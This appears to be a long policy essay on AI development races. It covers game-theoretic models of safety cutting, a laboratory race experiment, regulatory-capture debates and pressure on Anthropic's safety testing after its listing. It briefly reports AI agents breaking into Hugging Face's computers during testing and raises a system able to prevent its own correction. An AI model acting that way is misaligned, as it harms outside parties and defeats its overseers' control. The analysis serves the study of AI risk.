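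If racing is this dangerous, each government should prefer to hold back as long as the other does. Katzke and Futerman call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country should then race only if it expects the other to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a country does better by racing even if its rival holds back.

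The argument depends heavily on the assumption that winning alone is worth much less than mutual restraint. A government confident it could control a superintelligence would value winning alone more highly. The argument is also weak against someone who wants a general lead in technology without racing to superintelligence, a distinction Katzke and Futerman make themselves. It is hard to tell which race Trump has in mind, because he uses "superintelligence" as another name for AI (Hindustan Times' *AI almost completely good, but won't allow it to be stifled*).

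### When racing is worth the risk

An example with invented numbers shows how these beliefs interact. Suppose that racing raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%, but also raises the chance of disaster from 10% to 25%. The country values its own success at 1, the rival's success at v, and disaster at 0. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be about as bad as a disaster puts v near 0, and someone who hardly cares who wins puts it near 1.

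Racing avoids disaster 75% of the time, and slowing avoids it 90% of the time, so their expected values are:

- Racing: 0.75(0.7 + 0.3v) = 0.525 + 0.225v
- Slowing: 0.9(0.5 + 0.5v) = 0.45 + 0.45v

Racing is better only if v is below one third. Katzke and Futerman describe a similar case in which v is 0. In their case, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. It considers both outcomes equally bad. Katzke and Futerman accept that a government that cares only about its own survival would build it.

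The break-even value of v changes quickly with the danger of racing. The other numbers stay the same in this table:

| Chance of disaster when racing | Racing is better if v is below |
|---|---|
| 10% (no added danger) | 1.00 |
| 15% | 0.74 |
| 20% | 0.52 |
| 25% | 0.33 |
| 30% | 0.17 |
| 36% | Never better for v between 0 and 1 |

At the break-even point, raising the risk of disaster from racing by ten percentage points lowers the value of racing by 0.08. Raising the chance of being first while going slowly by ten points increases the value of slowing by 0.06, whereas adding 0.1 to v shifts the comparison by only about 0.02. The result therefore depends most on how much danger racing adds. The chance of being first is a close second, and matters slightly more to someone who puts v near 0. If ChinaTalk is right that a slowdown shrinks the lead less than people expect, the country might keep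 a 60% chance of being first, and slowing would then be better for any v from 0 to 1.

People still disagree widely about v. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* argues that authoritarian rule concerns how a country treats its own people and does not make it a threat to others. Amodei concedes that Chinese citizens would probably suffer most from AI-enabled repression. A reader who accepts this argument would put v higher than Bessent does. But v is not independent of the other numbers. If superintelligence gives its owner a decisive military advantage, a rival's victory is worse, which lowers v. Losing control of such a system is also more likely, however, which strengthens the case for slowing down.

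In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) study the same choice with a fuller model. They set the risk of catastrophe at 15% for racing and zero for pausing, and vary how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the prize for winning. If it is bad enough, each country has a selfish reason to pause. In the illustration, making disaster worse relative to a rival's victory has the same effect as raising v. They give reasons for the 15% figure, but fixing it hides how much the result depends on the risk. In surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

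The illustration also assumes that the rival does not react. If the rival raced too, each country's chance of being first could return to 50% while the danger stayed at 25%, and both would be worse off than if neither had raced.

### Whether the danger is overstated

Someone who thinks racing adds no danger should race whenever winning is better than losing. Trump has called the fears "a hoax" and said that robots taking over the world is "not going to happen". Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, also dismissed the risks as overblown. He had a financial interest in the question, since a slowdown could leave the chips Nvidia sells idle.

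Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects on more technical grounds. He told the French outlet Alliancy in September 2026 that large language models, the kind behind today's chatbots, are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. If he is right, making these models bigger will not soon produce a superintelligence, and halting their development would not prevent one. LeCun has also long compared AI safety to aviation safety. Engineers made aircraft reliable over decades of building and refining them, and could not have made jets safe before anyone had invented the jet engine.

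The political scientist James Fearon doubts that anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that people cannot yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that something can be hard to imagine without being improbable, as viruses were before modern medicine. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. The survey reflects serious concern but does not measure the danger. They also quote a review of the evidence that found extreme confidence hard to justify in either direction.

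LeCun's doubt about language models doesn't remove the more immediate danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did not need to match humans at everything to break into another company's computers.

The aviation comparison is more persuasive for weak systems than for strong ones. Developers did learn from the July attack, but MIRI's point about having only one attempt still applies to a system strong enough to prevent its own correction. Even with weaker systems, engineers need time to notice, understand and fix a flaw before they build something more capable, and a race gives them less time. Someone who believes in learning by use could therefore support pacing.

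In September, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, suggested that the industry did not need to slow down together, and mentioned that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. His position implies that a company can respond to a danger when it finds one. This works if every company looks hard enough and is willing to accept the disadvantages of waiting.

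An opinion piece in Observer proposes a middle course in which companies keep developing AI at full speed but test each model much more thoroughly before release, as drug companies do with medicines. This would protect customers from flaws that tests can find, but it would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during testing. Unlike most untested drugs, a potentially dangerous AI model can cause harm while still in the laboratory.

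### What delay would cost

The benefits of AI are part of the case for building it quickly. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that AI was "unleashing extraordinary prosperity and growth". In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects that AI could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development, and the investment platform LongPort reports that he predicts economies could grow by 10% to 20% a year. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, researchers quoted by Rendall and colleagues, think a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if nobody agrees to slow down.

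On those forecasts, delay is expensive. As a rough calculation, suppose that the world economy would grow by 2% a year before powerful AI arrives and by 10% or 20% a year afterwards. A one-year delay would leave the economy 7% smaller than it would otherwise have been if the faster rate is 10%, and 15% smaller if it is 20%, for as long as the fast growth lasts. People would also die that year of diseases that AI would have helped to cure.

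These losses are large, but a disaster could destroy all the benefits. Judged by output alone, a one-year delay would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of losing everything from 25% to below about 19% at the lower growth rate, or below 12% at the higher one. Amodei and his critics disagree about whether a year of safety work could achieve that. A shorter delay would need a smaller reduction in risk to be worthwhile.

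Slowing down might also delay the benefits of AI only a little because, as Fearon and others point out, new ideas still have to pass through procurement, production and everyday practice. If hospitals and factories take years to adopt what existing models can do, waiting a few more months for the next model may make little difference. Haste can also cause delay. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist John Thornhill warns that a disaster could set off a public backlash and excessive regulation. People who want the benefits soon therefore have a reason to prevent a major accident, although a backlash is only a possibility, while a planned delay is certain to postpone some benefits.

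### Who would write the rules

The remaining objection is that those calling for a slowdown may benefit from it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said Amodei's September proposal smacked of "regulatory capture", in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. He told companies that were scared of their unreleased models to slow down on their own and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they could face huge lawsuits if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack.

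Trump drew the opposite conclusion from the same facts, asking when business leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers by citing the economist George Stigler, who argued half a century ago that industries commonly seek regulation because it protects them from competitors. A licence or a long safety review can cost a large company far less than it would cost a new one.

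American AI companies have a commercial motive for seeking a slowdown, because they sell access to closed models and cheaper open models from China are catching up. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls it "very suspicious timing" to ask for one now. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, she says the companies have both real safety concerns and "commercial anxiety". The Chinese newspaper Global Times makes a harsher charge. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes its claim that Amodei wants to curb China's AI "through technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". Amodei's support for chip controls makes that suspicion easy to understand.

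Max von Thun, director of the anti-monopoly group Open Markets Institute Europe, warns against letting the companies form "a safety cartel". The phrase fits one part of Amodei's plan, an antitrust exemption that would let developers agree on limits to their rate of progress. Even if rivals agree to improve their products more slowly for safety, the agreement can also save them money and protect their market shares.

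Amodei's November plan has drawn similar criticism. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that companies with large legal teams end up writing the rules aimed at them and then use those rules to shut others out. He also says that Amodei offers nothing to constrain the regulators. That is overstated, since Amodei asks for a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary decisions, though such a process does not guarantee a fair regulator.

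Amodei's law would cover only frontier developers, so it would exempt a start-up with a modest model but not a company about to catch up with Anthropic, which is the competitor Anthropic has most reason to fear. The exemption answers only part of the charge. OpenAI's November proposal leaves open whether the leading companies would enforce its shared limits themselves. If they did, the result would be closer to von Thun's cartel than Amodei's law would be.

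None of this makes the danger less real. Von Thun himself thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held", and MIRI has no model to sell. Anthropic has also delayed its next model even though no law restrains its rivals, and Google has released four frontier models since mid-October. Anthropic's delay is some evidence of sincerity, though a company worried about lawsuits might do the same.

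Von Thun would take the decisions away from the companies. He points to the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, test them against attacks, secure them and report serious incidents. He would add competition rules that make it easier for customers to switch between AI providers. Several of the Act's requirements resemble what Amodei is asking Congress for, so the two men disagree more about how much influence developers should have over the rules than about what the rules should require.

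## Why rivals may cut safety when none of them wants to

Some leaders of AI companies warn that advanced AI could be catastrophic while building it as fast as they can. They may be sincere, since a company can prefer a slower race and still expect to lose if it slows down alone. Researchers have studied this situation with mathematical models since at least 2013, and more recently with an experiment in which people raced for money. The models help show which conditions lead rivals to cut safety, but they can't measure how dangerous a real race is.

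### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model, in which n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score finishes first.

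The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. At e = 0, the team does not mind who wins. (The earlier illustration of two countries used v for the value of a rival's success, so v is the same as 1 − e.)

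Suppose there are two teams, µ and e are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one team then lowers its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5% and its expected payoff to 0.595 × 0.9, or about 0.54. The rival's expected payoff falls to about 0.41, so it has a reason to cut its own safety too.

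The cuts stop when both teams reach 0.5. A team that went on to 0.4 would expect 0.595 × 0.4, or about 0.24, which is less than the 0.25 it gets by staying at 0.5. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where nobody gains by changing only their own. Each team again wins half the time, but there is now a 50% chance of disaster, so both expect half of what they would have if neither had cut safety.

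A team gains from a small cut in safety if the percentage rise in its chance of winning, multiplied by e, is greater than the percentage fall in its safety. The cutting stops when this is no longer true. Cutting safety from 1 to 0.9 is a 10% fall and raises the team's chance of winning by 19%. Cutting it from 0.5 to 0.4 is a 20% fall for the same 19% rise. The forum post *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible* derives a similar inequality after dropping some unrealistic assumptions from a simple two-player race.

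### What the teams know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues solved the model for three levels of information.

**No information.** No team knows anyone's capability, so all of them choose the same safety level. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when se/µ = 1/n, so

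s = µ/(en), or complete safety if µ is at least en.

**Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and the equilibrium is

s = x/(1 + e(n − 1)), up to a maximum of 1.

With two teams and e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The more capable team always wins. At µ = 1, the winner's average capability is 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3.

When information is public, every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. If the leader has safety s and a capability lead of Δ, the second team would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, which would also be its expected payoff. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. A lead of 0.2 allows a safety level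 of only 0.2 at e = 1, and 0.4 at e = 0.5.

The formulas give these chances of disaster at µ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.56 | 0.42 |

The race is safest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams use some of their advantage to be safer. This narrows the gaps between teams, so a team can overtake more rivals with a small cut in safety. If every team's capability is public, the leader may learn that a rival is close behind and cut safety to stay ahead.

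Whether private or public information is safer depends on enmity and on how much capability matters. In the table, they are equally dangerous at e = 1, but public information is safer at e = 0.5, because a leader that is at least 0.5 ahead can then choose complete safety. A lead that large occurs in a quarter of two-team races. When enmity is high and capability matters more than it does in the table, private information is safer.

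### Enmity, numbers and leads

In the model, lower enmity (e) always reduces the risk or leaves it at zero. Halving e makes two uninformed teams completely safe, because a 10% cut in safety would then gain a team only 9.5% instead of 19%. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects. Political leaders who say that nothing else matters if the other side wins are describing an e close to 1.

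Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. With public information, the best team's average lead over the next falls from 1/3 with two teams to 1/6 with five, so it has less room to take precautions without being overtaken. Adding teams can lower the risk when teams have private information and capability matters a lot. At µ = 4 and e = 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is less likely to be weak than the best of two.

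A larger µ also makes the race safer, because cutting corners makes up for a smaller gap in skill. For two teams with e = 1, raising µ from 1 to 2 lowers the risk to zero with no information, to 0.33 with private information and to 0.42 with public information. µ depends mostly on the technology, so nobody can do much about it, though funders can favour research in which taking risks brings little advantage.

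Crowded races are also more dangerous in a more recent model. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work.) As the number of firms grows, each devotes a larger share to speed. Above a certain number, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that they do so "because other firms are racing." A firm that stays out would suffer from a catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

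In this model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, they can put some of the extra resources toward safety. Under the model's assumptions, limiting computing power could therefore make a race between only a few developers less safe.

The lead's effect on safety may be the most useful result for policy. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can produce any desired level of safety, because that developer can be careful and still win. Amodei's plan to protect the American lead and use some of it to improve safety follows similar reasoning. But safety depends on the ratio of the lead to enmity (Δ/e), so if the measures that protect the lead also make rivals more hostile, they could cancel some of the safety gain.

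### A race with many rounds

Teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model choose their level of safety once. In *To regulate or not*, Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019) studied a race in which two teams choose again in every round and can respond to each other. Each round brings a small benefit, which the teams share in proportion to their speed, and the first to finish wins a large prize. An unsafe team skips precautions, which saves resources and lets it move faster.

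A team that plays unsafely may suffer a setback that destroys everything it has earned, and this becomes more likely with the share of rounds it plays unsafely. It may also be found out, in which case it loses its benefit for that round. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 players with three strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and conditionally safe, which means starting safely and then copying the rival's last move. Players tend to imitate others who are doing better, so successful strategies spread even if nobody calculates the best choice.

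In a short race, the final prize matters far more than the benefits along the way. In a simplified version of the payoffs, the prize is worth 1 and unsafe teams move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Payoffs are per unit of time, so finishing sooner is worth more. Two safe teams get 0.5 each, but a safe team racing an unsafe one gets almost nothing.

| Risk of setback if always unsafe | Both safe | Both unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival |
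|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.08 | 0.15 |

At a risk of 60%, each team does better by being unsafe whatever its rival does, but when both are unsafe, each gets 0.30 instead of the 0.50 it would get if both were safe. A rule that forced both to be safe would leave both better off. Han and colleagues call the range of risks where this happens the dilemma zone. At this speed, it runs from 33% to 78%.

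When the risk is below 33%, two unsafe teams do better than two safe ones, so a safety rule would leave them worse off. Above 78%, safe play spreads without a rule. If unsafe teams move at speed s, these boundaries are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s). With more than two teams, the dilemma zone between the boundaries grows and the zone where teams choose safety by themselves disappears, because a single unsafe team is enough to win the race.

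The risk of being caught cutting safety deters teams much more in a long race than in a short one. With the values Han and colleagues use, an unsafe team earns 2.4 per round against a safe rival, compared with 1 if both are safe. A 50% chance of being caught cuts the unsafe team's average benefit to 1.2 per round, even before counting the risk of a setback. In a short race, though, losing one round's benefit hardly matters next to the prize. This suggests that fines or bad publicity would only weakly deter developers who believe they are close to a decisive breakthrough.

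Han and colleagues also find that teams in a long race can be too cautious, and suggest encouraging them to take risks. That advice is hard to apply to AI because their measure of welfare includes only the racers. In the main version of the model, a setback harms only the unsafe team. In another, the racers share the harm, but it never reaches bystanders. If bystanders' losses counted too, rules would become worthwhile at lower levels of risk.

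### What people did in a laboratory race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment on how people behave in such a race. Participants were recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and the main analysis covers 338 people from 172 pairs. Each person played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps.

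If both players chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one. Whoever was ahead at the end received 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Only winners and tied players risked a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to how often they had played Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on their group.

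Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' attitudes to risk, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both the 60% and the 90% group.

The figure was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. That difference is significant in a simple comparison but not in a regression that controls for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The groups also differed in nationality, with South Africans making up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group.

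Playing Unsafe so often looks reckless at a maximum risk of 90%, because two players who always chose Safe would expect 59 units each, while two who always chose Unsafe would expect about 7. But a player who chose Unsafe once and Safe afterwards would beat an always-safe rival by half a step, and in a nine-round race would run only a 10% risk of a setback. A small cut in safety can therefore benefit a player even when a large one would be foolish, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

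The researchers then looked for other patterns. In one regression, the odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. That fits the idea that unsafe behaviour spreads because people don't want to be left behind. But in the type of analysis the researchers had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the estimated effect is less than half as large as in the most comparable regression and just misses statistical significance. Some of the pattern may therefore reflect differences between pairs.

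The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one further behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe, but this effect was barely significant in one version of the regression (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being further behind was associated with a slightly lower estimated chance of choosing Unsafe again. Fernández Domingos and Han call these findings exploratory and warn against interpreting them as causal.

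It is also unclear how well the results apply to AI companies. The participants were ordinary people playing for a few pounds over about 20 minutes, without boards, regulators, reputations or safety teams. A chief executive has more to lose from recklessness but also much more to gain from winning. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reports that frontier language models playing the same game followed more extreme policies than people did, so the results depend on who plays. The experiment is probably best read as evidence that a race can tempt people to take risks even if they have no special taste for risk.

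### If the winner does not take everything

Most of these models assume a single large prize. That may be right if the first company to build a superintelligence gains a permanent advantage. In today's market, several developers sell competing AI systems, and a follower can often match the leader within months. Losing one round of that competition is much less harmful than losing everything, which corresponds to a lower value of e.

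Companies could also agree to share the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such an agreement to Armstrong and colleagues' model. Every firm promises in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. This narrows the gap between winning and losing, so firms have less to gain by cutting corners.

For example, suppose that two firms with enmity e = 1 and public information each promise to give away two-thirds of their prize, and that they value donated money half as much as money they keep. According to Bova and colleagues' formula, the promise cuts effective enmity to 0.5 and the risk of disaster from 0.67 to 0.42. Each firm's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.29 even after the donation, because the prize is more likely to survive. Firms gain more from signing when the race is more dangerous.

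The promise to share the prize works only if all the firms sign and the winner keeps its word. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with transformative AI might be powerful enough to disrupt any legal attempt to enforce the agreement. The firms would also have to believe during the race that the winner will share, or the promise won't affect their behaviour.

### If rivals can see each other and respond

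Armstrong and colleagues' model also simplifies by fixing capability before the race starts. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead models two firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate as researchers learn more. Once the more advanced firm passes the threshold, a disaster can happen at any moment. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits, which are all that either firm cares about.

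If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, the only equilibrium is pacing, in which the leader pauses once it is a certain distance above the threshold and waits for either safety or its rival to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are possible, and the result depends on what each firm expects of the other. An agreement could make a big difference there, even without changing the technology, because it could change those expectations.

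Firms can sustain pacing more easily if safety research advances faster or if they care more about future profits. But if risk grows steadily as the leader pulls ahead of safety, both firms may still race, even when safety research is very fast, because each expects the other to.

Fudenberg and Koh reach a different conclusion about secrecy from Armstrong and colleagues. In their model, pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that stops pacing itself can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, an example of such a delay, though nobody has shown that the company was using the time to break an understanding with its rivals.

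The two conclusions differ because teams can respond to their rivals in only one of the models. If each team chooses only once, information mainly helps it decide how much risk to take given its position in the race. If teams can keep changing speed, information also lets them respond when a rival speeds up, which discourages the rival from doing so. Developers train and release AI systems repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's model seems closer to the present race. Armstrong and colleagues' model may fit the last stretch before a decisive breakthrough, when a rival would have no time to respond.

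A company needs to know promptly if a rival has sped up, but learning exactly how close the rival is may tempt the company to take another risk. In principle, an inspector could confirm that each company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing how capable its models were.

An important gap in these dynamic models is that firms cannot change how fast safety improves. The threshold in Fudenberg and Koh's model rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also gives both players the same fixed rate of safety learning, which it lists as a limitation. Real developers can move researchers and computing power into safety work, and may learn from one another's results.

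### If everyone bears the risk

A setback in the experiment hurts only the player who took the risk, whereas a real AI disaster could also harm rivals and the public. A company ignores the harm to others, so it takes more risk than it otherwise would. But it also has a reason to want its rivals to be careful, which makes mutual restraint more attractive.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to separate the harm that companies ignore from their desire to win. In its model, three developers advance from an AI that automates machine learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months if they race and 69 months under a common rule that maximises their joint payoff. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race and about 4% under the rule.

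The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the developers' eagerness to win at whatever level makes them race at that speed. The model can therefore show how much difference a common rule would make if AI companies were moving this fast and running this risk, but not that they are.

Judging by Gan's numbers, fear of losing the contest would probably also keep developers from slowing down by themselves. A month of delay lowers the value of a developer's prize by about 0.25%. With three developers, each counts only a third of the danger it adds for the group, so it would accept the delay if the month lowered the total hazard by more than 0.75 percentage points. At racing speed, a month lowers it by about 8.3 points, which would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 25% to roughly 27%. Developers that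 did not fear losing should therefore be glad to wait.

The contest's share of the danger depends on the order of the calculation. If Gan removes the contest first, more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule disappears. Averaged over both orders, the contest explains 65% of the gap. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, that average falls to 44%, so the harm that companies ignore becomes relatively more important.

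Gan finds that when one developer slows down alone, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and that one developer's example achieves much less than a common rule. The Harris School's article is more optimistic, suggesting that competitors should slow down if one company can credibly commit to caution.

In Gan's model, requiring more safety work without limiting the speed of development also has a limited effect. If every developer had to use a quarter of its computing power for safety, five times the assumed amount, the risk would fall from 75% to 54%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits but does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, so in the model it would not slow the race.

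Gan finds one way to slow the race without a speed limit. In Gan's model, if every developer published its discoveries immediately, rivals would get whatever a faster developer found, so none could gain by rushing and all would slow to the coordinated pace. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' formula, in which a lead of zero gives a safety level of zero, because their teams can still break a tie by cutting precautions. Close competition is dangerous mainly when a little haste can decide the winner. Gan also notes that real companies publish late, keep some research private, and have foreign rivals who read what they publish.

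### When competition rewards safety

Nearly all these results depend on the assumption that safety puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. A bank may pay more for a model that doesn't leak its customers' data. The developer then has a commercial reason to take precautions, just as it has one to adopt practices that attract good researchers.

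Demand for safer AI is easy to add to Armstrong and colleagues' model, although they do not do so. Suppose this demand makes up half the ground a team loses by taking precautions. For two uninformed teams with µ = e = 1, the risk then falls from 0.50 to zero. With public information, it falls from 0.67 to 0.42, the same improvement as halving enmity. If demand more than made up the lost ground, every team would choose complete safety, however much it disliked its rivals.

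Customer demand can reward safety only if enough customers can recognise it before they buy, though not all of them have to want it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that supplies AI to other firms. Both sides choose how much to invest in safety, and they bargain over fees. The supplier has a reason to invest if safety makes its AI more valuable to the firms and it can capture some of that value in its fees.

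Liability can have a similar effect by making the company that caused an accident pay for it. Its main weakness is that a company cannot pay more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit is less effective against catastrophes than against ordinary accidents. A court may also be unable to tell which precautions would have prevented the harm, or may act only after the race is over.

Competition is therefore most likely to reward companies for preventing frequent, visible failures that customers care about. It protects much less against a rare disaster, or against a model that causes harm before anyone can buy it, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

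## Whether competition has shortened safety testing

Safety testing happens inside companies, so outsiders learn about it mostly from leaks and from what the companies publish. The evidence of pressure to hurry is better, because Anthropic had to describe that pressure to investors when it went public in November 2026.

### What the pressure consists of

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October and sold its first public shares at $83 each. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, valuing the company at about $2 trillion (The Korea Times, *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*, 2026), and closed at just over $97 (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Anthropic completed the sale the next day, having sold 1.127 billion shares for about $93.5 billion, nearly all of which went to the company (Anthropic,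 2026). A private placement with Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others raised another $26 billion.

A company at that price has to keep growing, and its growth depends on new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. By the end of October, its revenue was running at $81 billion a year (The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share*), so recent models were bringing in roughly $1.2 billion a week. Delaying a release by a week would cost much less, since most customers would keep paying for existing models. But after six months without a release, the company would have only models more than six months old, which now bring in less than a fifth of its revenue.

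Anthropic's costs are much less flexible than its income. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay by use, according to The Indian Express's *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Some large customers have agreed to spend a minimum amount, but others can cut their spending by using Claude less. Anthropic has to pay for much of its computing capacity whether or not anyone uses it. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* puts the computing bills due over the next 12 months at more than $70 billion.

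Even so, Anthropic could afford to wait, since it had $131 billion on hand even before the listing (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The greater danger is probably losing customers to a rival with a better model. Yeni Şafak reports that Anthropic concedes in the prospectus that its safety measures could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals. Mowshowitz takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement.

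Anthropic's outside shareholders have little formal power to demand an early release. According to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can choose most of the board. The law also requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to balance profit against its stated public purpose. But investors can sell their shares, and the founders own about 10% of the company.

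On the day of the listing, Amodei promised that Anthropic would take as long as it needed to be confident in its systems. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", he said, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Eleven days later he announced the delay to the next pretraining run, so a delay was still possible after the listing.

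OpenAI has put off its own listing, possibly for both safety and commercial reasons. Sam Altman said the delay was to address safety concerns, according to Business Today, while Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI wanted to see how the market received Anthropic.

Anthropic's prospectus also warns that AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). The warning is good evidence that the company sees the problem, but it doesn't show that Anthropic has cut any particular test. Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is not necessarily an admission that testing will be rushed. Jay Ritter, a specialist in public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*),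 though Anthropic's is still much longer than SpaceX's, which takes up 38 pages.

Complaints about testing often treat three different problems as one. A developer may skip or shorten a test. It may release a model despite a worrying test result. Or the test may be unable to measure the model, however long it runs. Competition can contribute to all three, but more testing time would directly fix only the first.

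### One week for GPT-4o

The best-documented case of shortened safety testing is that of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched on 13 May 2024. That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had pressed its safety staff to rush through a new set of tests for catastrophic risks to meet a launch date its leaders had already chosen. Three people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that the company had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began, and one of them said, "We basically failed at the process".

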